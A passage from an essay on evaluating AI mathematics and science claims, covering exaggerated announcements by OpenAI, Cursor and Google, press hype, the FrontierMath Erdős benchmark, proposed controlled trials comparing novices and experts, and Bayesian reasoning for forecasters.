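Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, nearly five times as high. But the two rates probably measure different things. The 45% seems to come from a chart that OpenAI published in September. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) describes the chart as showing the pass rate on a selected set of open problems, with a peak near 48%. Suppose 800 of the 4,000 problems were about as hard as those in the chart and the rest were too hard for the model. If it solved 45% of the 800 and none of the others, it would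 solve 360 problems, or 9% of the total, so the choice of problems alone could explain the gap.

The missing prompts are a bigger gap, because OpenAI published them for only ten of the 372 results. OpenAI told Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. A single prompt can include much more than the conjecture Liam Price pasted in. The one for the cycle double cover contained two pages of instructions, including a list of mistakes to avoid. Even if OpenAI chose the ten published prompts at random and none contained a hint, that would not rule out hints in a quarter of all the prompts, because a random ten would miss them about 6% of the time. The ten are weaker evidence still if OpenAI chose them for some other reason.

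Averages can mislead too. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. But the zeta function proof didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing. A reader who sees the famous proof and the three-hour figure in the same news story will probably assume that the proof took three hours.

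A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI had heard rumours that two of the seven were solved, and then set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few others. Even a vague rumour helps a company decide where to spend money, and TechSpot reports that this effort cost millions of dollars in computing. An outsider with the same model, but without the rumour or the money, might never have produced the proof.

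### Help that the summary leaves out

In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had run its model on the First Proof problems with "limited human supervision". Staff suggested strategies, chose among attempts, and passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

That is more candid than most announcements. But OpenAI says only that the help applied to "some attempts" or "some problems", without saying which. It also added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate what its staff did, which is less useful than a record of what they typed. So outsiders can't tell how many of the five proofs that OpenAI thought correct needed a person's help.

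Four days before that account, the technology site eWeek published Harvey's (2026) article *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. The headline doesn't mention human help, and it presents as fact what OpenAI said had a "high chance of being correct". The problems weren't impossible either, since the mathematicians who set them had already solved them all.

The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that human input of this kind broke the rules of First Proof. Kolda, who contributed problem 10, noticed that the two public models that solved it had a different kind of help, from a published technique they didn't cite. She suspected this only because their answers were so alike, and she had to find the source herself.

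People can also help a system through the material they give it. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his team had answered but not yet published. Certain packages of bacterial genes build their own protein shells, but to enter a new cell they need tails from bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The team wanted to know how the same package could turn up in many species. Within two days the co-scientist's top hypothesis was that the shells can use tails from many kinds of phage, which the team had already confirmed in the laboratory. The BBC reported that AI had cracked in two days a superbug problem that took scientists years.

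The comparison is misleading because the scientists spent much of those years on experiments, and the co-scientist did none. New Scientist later reported that the team had also given the system their own 2023 paper, which showed that these genes take tails from phages. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from a wider range of phages. This was a good inference, and nobody had published it. Google was more careful in its announcement than the BBC was in its headline, and acknowledged that the experiments had come first and that the system drew on decades of published research. A non-expert would not have had the question, the right paper, or a way to test the answer.

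### "No progress" and "from scratch"

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on problems that it said had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". But Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting proofs relied on recent ideas. One proof gave a better limit on how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Its central argument had appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but OpenAI's paper presented it as its own. The other proof settled a long-standing question about groups, a basic kind of object in algebra, by combining ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

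Miller called this research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. It also edited the announcement to call the problems "long-standing" and removed the mention of a decade without progress. The original phrase made the model's achievement look larger by comparing it with where the problems stood ten years earlier.

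The price was also misunderstood. OpenAI wrote on its page that the tokens for all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, but the programmer Simon Willison thought each solution cost that much. He also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt but failed to solve.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, had similar trouble in January 2026. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, announced that hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents had built a web browser in a week, writing over 3 million lines of code. The blog post *Cursor's Ambitious AI Project* (2026) describes a functional browser built "entirely from scratch", though it also quotes Truell as saying "It kind of works!" Programmers who looked at the code found that it used existing libraries for some of the basic work, such as reading HTML and laying out parts of the page. Those jobs are much more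 central to a browser than drawing text and graphics, for which it can reasonably borrow code.

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, had described it more modestly, as an experiment in running hundreds of agents on a single project and coordinating their work (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). The browser was one of several projects in that research (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). The critics were right about "from scratch", but a browser that kind of works is a decent result for such an experiment.

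A programmer called embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity for Cursor's browser that they tried to build one with a single agent. After three days they had a browser that could display web pages, written in 20,000 lines of Rust with no outside Rust libraries. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, calls it "really impressive" and puts Cursor's browser, also written in Rust, at about 1.6 million lines, roughly 80 times as many. The two browsers don't have the same features, so some of the extra code may be useful. But a rough browser evidently doesn't require a large number of agents, and Cursor's announcement had made its work look harder to copy than it was.

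### Executives and the press

The claim about Erdős problems grew as people passed it on. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on Bloom's website and thought it looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, and "it just told me there was a reference", he said to Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

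According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open". Weil called them "previously unsolved" and added that they had all been open for decades. Both men said correctly that GPT-5 had found or identified something, but finding a solution can mean locating it in the existing literature or working it out, and only the second meaning made sense once Weil had called the problems unsolved. Fortune (2025) reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution.

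*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined where exaggeration in science news starts. The researchers compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They looked for advice, causal claims and conclusions about humans that went further than the paper did.

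| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, after an exaggerated release | News stories, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures imply that about 70% of the stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a press release that already contained the exaggeration. Journalists added their own exaggerations less often.

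The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated stories, because some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. It also used the research paper as the standard for accuracy, but AI companies often announce results before outsiders have reviewed a paper, or without a paper. Executives can also spread exaggerated claims without journalists by posting directly to the public.

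Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerating gets a press release more news coverage. Among releases about correlations, 57% of the exaggerated ones and 50% of the others got any coverage, a difference that could easily be chance. Releases that included a caveat about causation did no worse, and may have done better. We don't know whether these findings apply to AI companies, whose announcements get far more attention than a typical university's.

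### Do fewer people see the correction?

The Erdős case doesn't fit this part of the pattern, because more people may have read about the correction than saw Weil's post. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and that most of the original posts disappeared. By then the mistake was a news story. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, joked about it.

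It is a reasonable guess that corrections to AI announcements reach fewer people than the announcements do, but nobody seems to have counted the readers of either. Corrections probably spread well when they embarrass somebody famous. The corrections about Rosie's vaccine mostly concerned who had done which step, and they were much less appealing than the original story.

How a company makes a correction matters too. Deleting a post stops it from spreading, but also makes it harder to check what the company claimed. OpenAI kept a public history of changes to its October release, so Leech and colleagues could count three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired within days. They consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

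### Dismissals that went out of date

By 22 October 2025, a few days after Weil's post, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had drawn a much bigger conclusion from the Erdős story. In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), she took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own.

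Sawhney said ChatGPT had told him that the answer was in a paper. Weil, not ChatGPT, presented the solutions as new, so his post was evidence about OpenAI's publicity but hardly any about its model. Less than three months later, Price and Barreto had a solution to problem 728 that nobody could find in the literature. The unit distance disproof followed in May.

Better-informed people made the same kind of mistake. In February 2026, Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math", three months before the disproof. In *Accelerating mathematics*, a blog post from early 2026, the author is surprised that any non-expert could hope to contribute to research mathematics with tools that experts also have. The author was right that an expert could see within minutes that most amateur "breakthroughs" were wrong. But the argument assumes that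 experts have already tried the tools on everything worth trying. Price got his proof in April with a model that any specialist could have bought, on a problem where the specialists had kept to their own approach.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, criticised particular AI results without predicting that better ones wouldn't come. In February he said that certain parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result so far. In May he called the unit distance disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. He could say this without retracting his earlier criticism.

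Another common dismissal, that the models only recombine what people have already written, is too quick, though the August results make it understandable. Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems in the October release, and still called the solutions "deeply creative", in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Mathematicians also build on one another's tricks. Missing credit is a good reason to complain about a paper, but it isn't a measure of how hard the remaining steps were.

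### Who gains from exaggeration and dismissal?

AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and an impressive result helps attract all three. They also have a reason to hurry, since a rival may announce something similar first. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but mathematicians had to wait two weeks for the details.

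People within one company can have different incentives. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit in the August paper, while a "big PR machine" wanted to sound as impressive as possible. The mathematicians have a reputation among specialists to protect, but whoever writes the announcement answers mainly to people who will never read the paper.

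AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to set up, tried to change this. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 survey replies, asks companies not to treat mathematical results as "marketing vehicles". It asks them to disclose the prompts, time taken and estimated cost for every result, along with how they chose their problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI followed some of this advice in October, but declined the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use.

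Critics have interests too. Hassabis and LeCun worked for OpenAI's competitors, and some of the firms that disputed Anthropic's claims about Mythos sell rival security tools. Miller wants credit for his own work, and he may well deserve it. A columnist gets more readers by writing about a company's humiliation than by carefully explaining what "open" means on a website. Mathematicians whose careers depend on proving theorems may prefer to believe that a machine can't prove them.

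People who wrongly dismiss AI are also less likely to be held to account than people who overstate what it has done. Bloom could refute Weil almost at once because the papers already existed. But nobody can refute a prediction that AI won't solve major problems until AI solves one, and by then few people will look up who made the prediction.

### Questions to ask about an announcement

- How many problems did the developer try, and who chose them? OpenAI's internal model had a success rate of 9% on one set of problems and about 45% on another.
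- Do the time and cost belong to the famous result or to the average one? The three hours of computing in October didn't apply to the zeta function proof.
- What did the system receive besides the question? Penadés's team gave the co-scientist its own earlier paper, and most of OpenAI's October prompts are still unpublished.
- Which particular results needed human help? OpenAI disclosed in February that some did, but not which.
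- How much had other people already published? Miller's argument was ten years old when it appeared in OpenAI's paper.
- What does the key phrase leave out? Cursor's browser "from scratch" contained other people's code for some of its basic jobs.
- Did somebody closer to the work make a smaller claim? Sellke wrote "listed as open" before Weil wrote "unsolved".
- Has anyone managed it with less? One person with one agent made a working browser in three days.
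- If a critic dismisses the result, is the complaint about the announcement or about what AI can do, and when did they make it? Bloom's correction is still right, while Scientific American's "nowhere near" lasted three months.

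## What evidence would separate expert-level from widely available capability?

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complains that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability doesn't come from controlled tests. People announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what those attempts cost, how much humans guided the system, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

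Adamczewski and Bloom list these four shortcomings and add a fifth, that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems. Without such a comparison, an outsider can't tell whether a result required the newest model or last year's would have been enough.

The August announcement from OpenAI has the first two shortcomings. OpenAI called its ten results "a selection" and gave the cost of finding those ten. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but he didn't say how many. He also wrote that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem, so even the failures are weak evidence of what the model could do with more money. Tao had described the general pattern in April as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures"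 in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

Fixing all five shortcomings would show how good a system is, but not who can use it. A system has expert-level capability at a task if it does as well as specialists using their usual tools. That capability is widely available if novices using a public model do as well as those specialists. Testing for expert-level capability requires a system and specialists, and testing for wide availability also requires novices.

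### A benchmark with a fixed list and a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems, is the most careful attempt so far to address Tao's complaints. Bloom chose the 68 from 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human found it.

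Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, 72 hours, no human guidance and no internet access. It works in a published harness that includes an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program, Comparator, checks that the proof matches the benchmark's exact statement. Because the list of problems is fixed in advance, failures count as well as successes, and every model is tested on the same problems.

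Astra scored 3% by disproving problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proving problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored 0%. These scores date from 1 September 2026, and newer models have come out since. Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of Astra, so the only model that scored above zero was still internal at the time, but by October anyone could pay to use it.

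Two successes are little evidence for ranking models. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 68 runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model that scored 0 out of 68 could still have a true success rate of up to about 5%. Repeated attempts give better evidence. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so its two successes weren't luck. The other models had only one attempt at each problem, so one of them might solve problem 74 half the time and have failed on its single attempt.

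Even the budget was hard to control. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the test ran, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the limit had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and disallowed a disproof of problem 1, which had cost $405, but they couldn't correct for Astra's pacing. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 left, and it might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct amount.

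Contamination is the shortcoming that the test procedure can't remove. Using open problems prevents the crudest form, because a model can't copy a solution that doesn't exist. But a famous open problem may need only a small change to a published method, and experts can take a long time to decide whether a proof contains a new idea.

Solutions also enter the training data of later models. By 29 October, someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom propose to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends. That is reasonable, but the easier problems will probably be solved first, so the remaining list will get harder, and a better model could score lower on it than an older one did on the full list. Comparing both models on the remaining problems avoids this, but leaves fewer and fewer problems to test them on.

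Finally, the Lean requirement probably makes the scores understate mathematical ability. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite. On this benchmark, a model could find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

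### Several success rates from one list

The same 68 problems give very different rates, depending on what counts as a success.

| What counts as solved | Problems | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt, $300 limit | 2 | 3% |
| Astra, any of Epoch's attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 | 7% |
| Anybody, by any method, by 29 October 2026 | 17 | 25% |

The first rate estimates the chance that a customer with $300 will solve a problem of this kind. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, because most of the money goes to failed attempts. The second rate includes larger budgets and repeated attempts, and comes to about $44,000 per solution. The third includes OpenAI's October release, which solved many of the 17, and can only rise over time.

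Announcements are closest to the third kind. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results such as the unit distance disproof an "existence proof", meaning they show that AI can do such work at all. A single success is enough to show that, however many failures came before it. Estimating a success rate requires counting the failures too, on a list of problems chosen without knowing which ones the system could solve.

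A success rate depends as much on the list of problems as on the attempts to solve them. OpenAI's internal model got results on 9% of its 4,000 problems, about three times Astra's rate, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the problems and budgets were different. Google DeepMind's 9 successes out of 353 also need careful interpretation, because the 353 were formal statements that volunteers happened to have written, including parts and variants of the same problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine successes covered seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved.

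Running the same model more than once can raise the share of problems it solves. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test of 48 very hard problems with known answers, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting any problem solved in either run gives eight (17%).

### Six groups

A full test of who can do a task needs six groups: novices with web search, novices with a public model, the public model alone, experts with web search, experts with the public model, and the developer's own system. When the public model works alone, it gets a plain, fixed prompt, and testers grade its first answer. Testers can answer a different question by comparing each pair of groups.

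| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Experts with search, against novices with search | What training is worth without AI |
| Novices with the model, against novices with search | Uplift for novices |
| Experts with the model, against experts with search | Uplift for experts |
| Experts with the model, against novices with the model | What training still adds when everyone has AI |
| Novices with the model, against the model alone | What a novice adds, or spoils |
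| The developer's system, against the public model alone | What a better model, harness, budget and staff add together |

The last comparison combines several causes. Running the public model in the developer's harness, with the same budget, would separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

Researchers can randomly assign people to use a tool, but they can't randomly assign them an education. Experts also differ from novices in age, confidence and interest in the subject, so the first and fourth comparisons measure the combined effect of these differences and training. It would help to ask all participants how much they have used AI models, since a practised novice like Liam Price may do better than a specialist who has never tried one.

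None of the studies described so far has all six groups. The biology trials compared novices with and without models, and the written one added experts without AI on some tests. First Proof runs models and harnesses without a human operator. People often guess how a missing group would have performed. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who worked with Tao on a large set of AI-assisted results, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area might have got any one of them in a few months. His team, working mostly outside their own areas, needed a day or two. He is well placed to judge, but his figure of a few months is an estimate, because no group of experts tried the same problems without AI.

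### An invented trial

Suppose mathematicians contribute 40 unpublished lemmas, and each of the six groups has 40 people or runs. Within each group, every person or run gets a different lemma and a day to prove it. Referees who don't know which group a proof came from mark it right or wrong. The numbers below are invented. Versions A and B differ only in the second and third rows.

| Group | Proofs in version A | Proofs in version B |
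|---|---|---|
| Novices with search | 2 (5%) | 2 (5%) |
| Novices with the public model | 18 (45%) | 6 (15%) |
| Public model alone | 20 (50%) | 8 (20%) |
| Experts with search | 16 (40%) | 16 (40%) |
| Experts with the public model | 30 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Developer's system | 34 (85%) | 34 (85%) |

In version A, the model raises the novices' success rate by 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points. For two groups of *n* people with success rates *p* and *q*, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

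(*p* − *q*) ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*].

With *p* = 0.45, *q* = 0.05 and *n* = 40, this gives 40 ± 17, or 23 to 57 points. The model clearly helps novices, but how much is uncertain.

The model raises the experts' rate by 75 − 40 = 35 points. The interaction between expertise and tool is the novices' gain minus the experts' gain, 40 − 35 = 5 points. A positive interaction means that the model helps novices more and narrows the gap. But the estimate depends on four groups, each with its own sampling error, so its interval is much wider, from −21 to 31 points. Because that interval includes both negative and positive values, the trial doesn't show whether novices or experts gain more. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 280 people in each group.

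In version A, novices with the model succeed 45% of the time and experts with search 40%. The interval for that difference runs from −17 to 27 points, so the novices may be somewhat worse. Still, the best reading is that a public model has brought novices roughly to the level of experts who have only search, so the capability is both expert-level and widely available. Experts remain useful, since their success rate with the same model is 30 points higher than the novices'.

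Version B has the opposite result. The novices' gain falls to 10 points and the interaction becomes 10 − 35 = −25 points, with an interval from −49 to −1. Novices with the model are 25 points behind experts with search. Poor prompting by novices can't fully explain this gap, because the model alone gets only 20%. Experts with the model do far better than either the model alone or experts with search, so the experts and the model must each contribute something the other lacks. In this version, the model is a powerful tool for specialists but not yet a widely available capability.

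The developer's system proves 34 lemmas out of 40 in both versions, and an announcement based on that result would read exactly the same.

The size of each gain also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds. In version A, the model multiplies the novices' odds of success by about 16 and the experts' by 4.5, although their gains in percentage points are nearly equal. In version B, the multipliers are 3.4 for novices and 4.5 for experts, which look similar, although experts gain 25 percentage points more. A researcher who picks the scale after seeing the results can therefore choose the conclusion. Percentage points are better for estimating how many more people will succeed, and odds are often more convenient when tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

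### What such a trial would cost

The biology laboratory trial is the best guide to costs. METR estimates that it cost $1.9 million, with four people working on it for over a year. That isn't unusually expensive for the field. The LAB-Bench questions cost an estimated $2.9 million, though researchers can reuse them on every new model. Most of the trial's costs were fixed, so having the same participants try another model would have added little to the total.

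At TasteVal's average of $9,123 per expert attempt, the two expert groups would add about $730,000 to the cost of the invented trial. METR also warns that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Success is easy to define for a lemma, because a proof is either right or wrong, but most scientific work lacks such a clear test.

Time may be a bigger obstacle to these trials than money. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR's account proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted between them.

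### Hints, controls and other precautions

Graded hints would measure expert help more precisely than a yes-or-no record of whether someone received it. Testers can write hints that reveal progressively more and find the lowest level at which each group succeeds. For Erdős problem 1196, the first level would be the bare conjecture. The second would suggest looking at chains of divisors, the third would add choosing the chain at random, and the fourth would name the von Mangoldt weights. If novices with a model needed the fourth level and experts with the same model needed only the second, the experts' training would have replaced about two hints on this problem. The tests that gave cheap models an isolated function from FreeBSD included a large hint from the start, since somebody had already found the right place to look.

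This rules out the possibility that a small-looking hint gave away most of the solution. Each rung needs new participants, because nobody can forget a hint, so four rungs take four times as many people as one. The hints also have to be written by someone who knows a solution and hasn't seen any attempts, since otherwise the writer can keep adjusting them until the model succeeds. If a problem has several solutions, a hint towards one may distract someone who was close to another.

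Negative controls are cases in which the right response is "no", such as the repaired code that several cheap models still called flawed. A mathematical version would ask for a proof of a plausible but false lemma. If a system claims to prove the lemma, it is producing text that is convincing but wrong, and its other proofs deserve more suspicion. Testers can also mix wrong proofs in with the answers to see whether the referees notice, or give some participants a true but useless hint to check whether any extra sentence makes people try harder. The drawback is that experts have to construct falsehoods good enough to fool a strong model, then spend time grading answers that can't lead to a discovery.

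Lean removes much of the need to test with false lemmas, because it won't accept a proof of one. FrontierMath Erdős still includes some false statements that arose naturally. Astra disproved problems 1 and 74, both of which Erdős had expected to be true.

A different control removes a system's sources. *From Solvers to Research* describes an "AlphaZero Test", proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a theorem prover must settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. This would rule out retrieval almost completely. But it would be much harsher than any test we give human mathematicians, who also learn from books, and it can't be run on an ordinary language model, which has already been trained on them.

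Unpublished lemmas like First Proof's rule out copying, and each is known to have a proof. But few are available, and each set is new only the first time it is used. Open problems are easier to find but aren't guaranteed to have a solution. Another Epoch benchmark asks for a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm. Adamczewski and Bloom say that between 10% and 40% of its problems may have no solution of the required kind, so a perfect system might score only 60%.

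Testers can also keep part of a problem set from the developer. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If a model did much better on the 28 than on the 20, that would suggest an unfair advantage. With only six problems solved per run, though, the difference would have to be very large to tell it from chance.

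A fixed budget of money and time stops one group from winning by making more attempts. Scientific American's article on the 2025 Olympiad describes how models often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, which human contestants can't do. Experts and novices need equal limits too, which they didn't have in the written biology trial.

A low spending limit hides what a determined user could achieve. Astra's proofs of problems 548 and 571 cost $363 and $617, so both exceeded the $300 limit. Testing at $30, $300 and $3,000 per problem would show how quickly success rises with spending, but the $3,000 tests would cost about $200,000 for a single model on 68 problems.

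Pre-registration means publishing a study's main question, measure, sample size and analysis before collecting data. This makes it hard to hide a failed trial or switch to whichever measure came out best. In the invented trial, it would settle the choice between percentage points and odds. The organisers of the laboratory trial also collected forecasts in advance. Most domain experts and skilled forecasters expected models to help more than they did, and without written forecasts, many would probably have remembered being less confident. Pre-registration costs little money, but it can commit researchers to a poor plan. The laboratory trial's main measure had little statistical power because so few people finished. Researchers can still report a better analysis afterwards if they say they chose it later.

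### What a developer should disclose

Few developers will pay for a six-group trial before every announcement. They can still publish enough for outsiders to see which claims the evidence supports. Tao's essay offers a useful template. Its basic hypothesis is that *some* AI tools will, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, do *some* research tasks with *some* success rate. People who argue about whether AI "can do mathematics" have often filled in those blanks differently without noticing. A minimum disclosure would fill them in:

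- The exact model, the date, and who could use the model on that date.
- The user's training in the field, their practice with AI models, and anyone they consulted.
- Everything the system received, including full prompts, files, hints, tools, web access and the code of the harness.
- Every problem attempted, including failures, and how the developer chose them.
- The number of attempts at each problem, the total cost of all of them, and who or what picked the answer to publish.
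- The closest earlier work, and how people searched for it.
- Who judged the result, whether they were independent, and what they had to repair.
- At least one comparison on the same task, such as a cheaper public model or an expert without AI. If there was none, the developer should say so.

First Proof already publishes most of this evidence, including referee reports and system logs. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, asks individual authors to include a shorter version in each paper, in a section on the tools and computing they used.

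Tao would set a stricter condition for publication. He thinks authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if Lean has verified the proof. That rule is sensible for journals with too few referees, but it would be bad for measuring capability, because the typical amateur result is a long proof that the amateur can't explain. Leaving those proofs out would hide both the amateurs' successes and their failures. A public log of attempts could include them without a referee having to read each one.

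In computer security and biology, publishing a full prompt may help someone do harm. A developer could instead give the prompts and transcripts to an outside tester, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and publish everything else on the list. The number of attempts, the user's training and the cost of the failures don't help an attacker much, and they are the details announcements most often leave out.

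## How should a non-expert's success change a forecast?

Forecasters of AI progress often have to work from single events, and the same event can support opposite conclusions. Liam Price's proof of Erdős problem 1196 showed that the model didn't need a mathematician to guide it, which is a reason to forecast a slightly earlier date for AI doing research without people. But if someone with no training can get a proof in 80 minutes, the problem may have been easier than its age suggested, or the literature may already have contained most of the idea. Either would make the proof weaker evidence that AI has expert ability.

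Both conclusions can be right, because the skill a user needs and the number of other problems the model can solve are separate matters. Price's proof is good evidence that the user needs little skill, but poor evidence about other problems. Even the best model solved only two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

A failure to reproduce a result is also ambiguous. Suppose a company announces a proof from an internal model, and outsiders who give the same problem to the best public model fail to get one. The company's model may be better, or its staff may have helped. Either way, non-experts can't get such proofs today, but the forecasts for next year differ. If the better model explains the gap, non-experts will be able to get such proofs once the company sells a model as good. If the staff's help explains it, customers may still need an expert after that release.

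### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It works by comparing how likely the evidence would be under each explanation.

Suppose an AI system is either broad or narrow. A broad system solves 20% of the research problems in its field, published or not. A narrow system mostly assembles solutions that are nearly complete in the literature, so it solves 5% of the problems on public lists and only 1% of unpublished ones. Before seeing any evidence, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is broad.

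A novice then gives the system a problem from a public list and gets a correct proof. If 100 systems, 20 broad and 80 narrow, were each given one such problem, four of the broad systems (20%) and four of the narrow ones (5%) would solve it. Half of the successful systems would be broad, so the forecaster's estimate that the system is broad should rise from 20% to 50%.

Odds make the same calculation quicker:

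odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if broad ÷ chance of the evidence if narrow)

The odds before are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the ratio in brackets is 20% ÷ 5% = 4. The odds after are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

Next, the novice mentions having tried nine other problems from the list without success. If the attempts are independent, a broad system would have a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of failing all nine, and a narrow one would have a 63% chance (0.95⁹). Finally, mathematicians give the system ten unpublished problems, and it solves two.

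| Evidence | Chance if broad | Chance if narrow | Ratio | Probability that the system is broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| A novice solves one public problem | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |
| Nine other attempts failed | 13% | 63% | 0.21 | 18% |
| The system solves two of ten unpublished problems | 30% | 0.4% | 73 | 94% |

The unpublished problems change the estimate most, because a narrow system would almost never solve two of them. They could also have lowered it. The estimate would have been 38% with one solved and 2% with none. Counting all ten tries cancels the whole effect of the original success, because one success in ten is about as far from what a broad system would do as from what a narrow one would.

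These figures assume that a narrow system does worse on unpublished problems. If it solved 5% of those too, two successes out of ten would raise the estimate only to 46%. So a fresh test is most valuable when the main worry is that the system found its answers in the literature.

The forecaster also initially treated the novice's attempt as the only one. Someone who expects people to announce only their successes should react much less. If 60 people each try a different public problem, even a narrow system will produce at least one success 95% of the time, so news of a success raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%.

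This calculation would be the same for an expert, because it assumes each kind of system does equally well whoever uses it. The novice's lack of training matters when we ask whether the system needs an expert to guide it. Suppose novices solve 10% of the public problems if it doesn't and 1% if it does, and the forecaster starts at 50% for each possibility. The success raises the probability that no expert is needed to 91%, and the nine failures lower it to 81%. The same ten attempts lowered the earlier estimate from 20% to 18%.

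### What forecasters expected of the biology trial

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people taken before the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices were known. The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. They predicted what share of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks.

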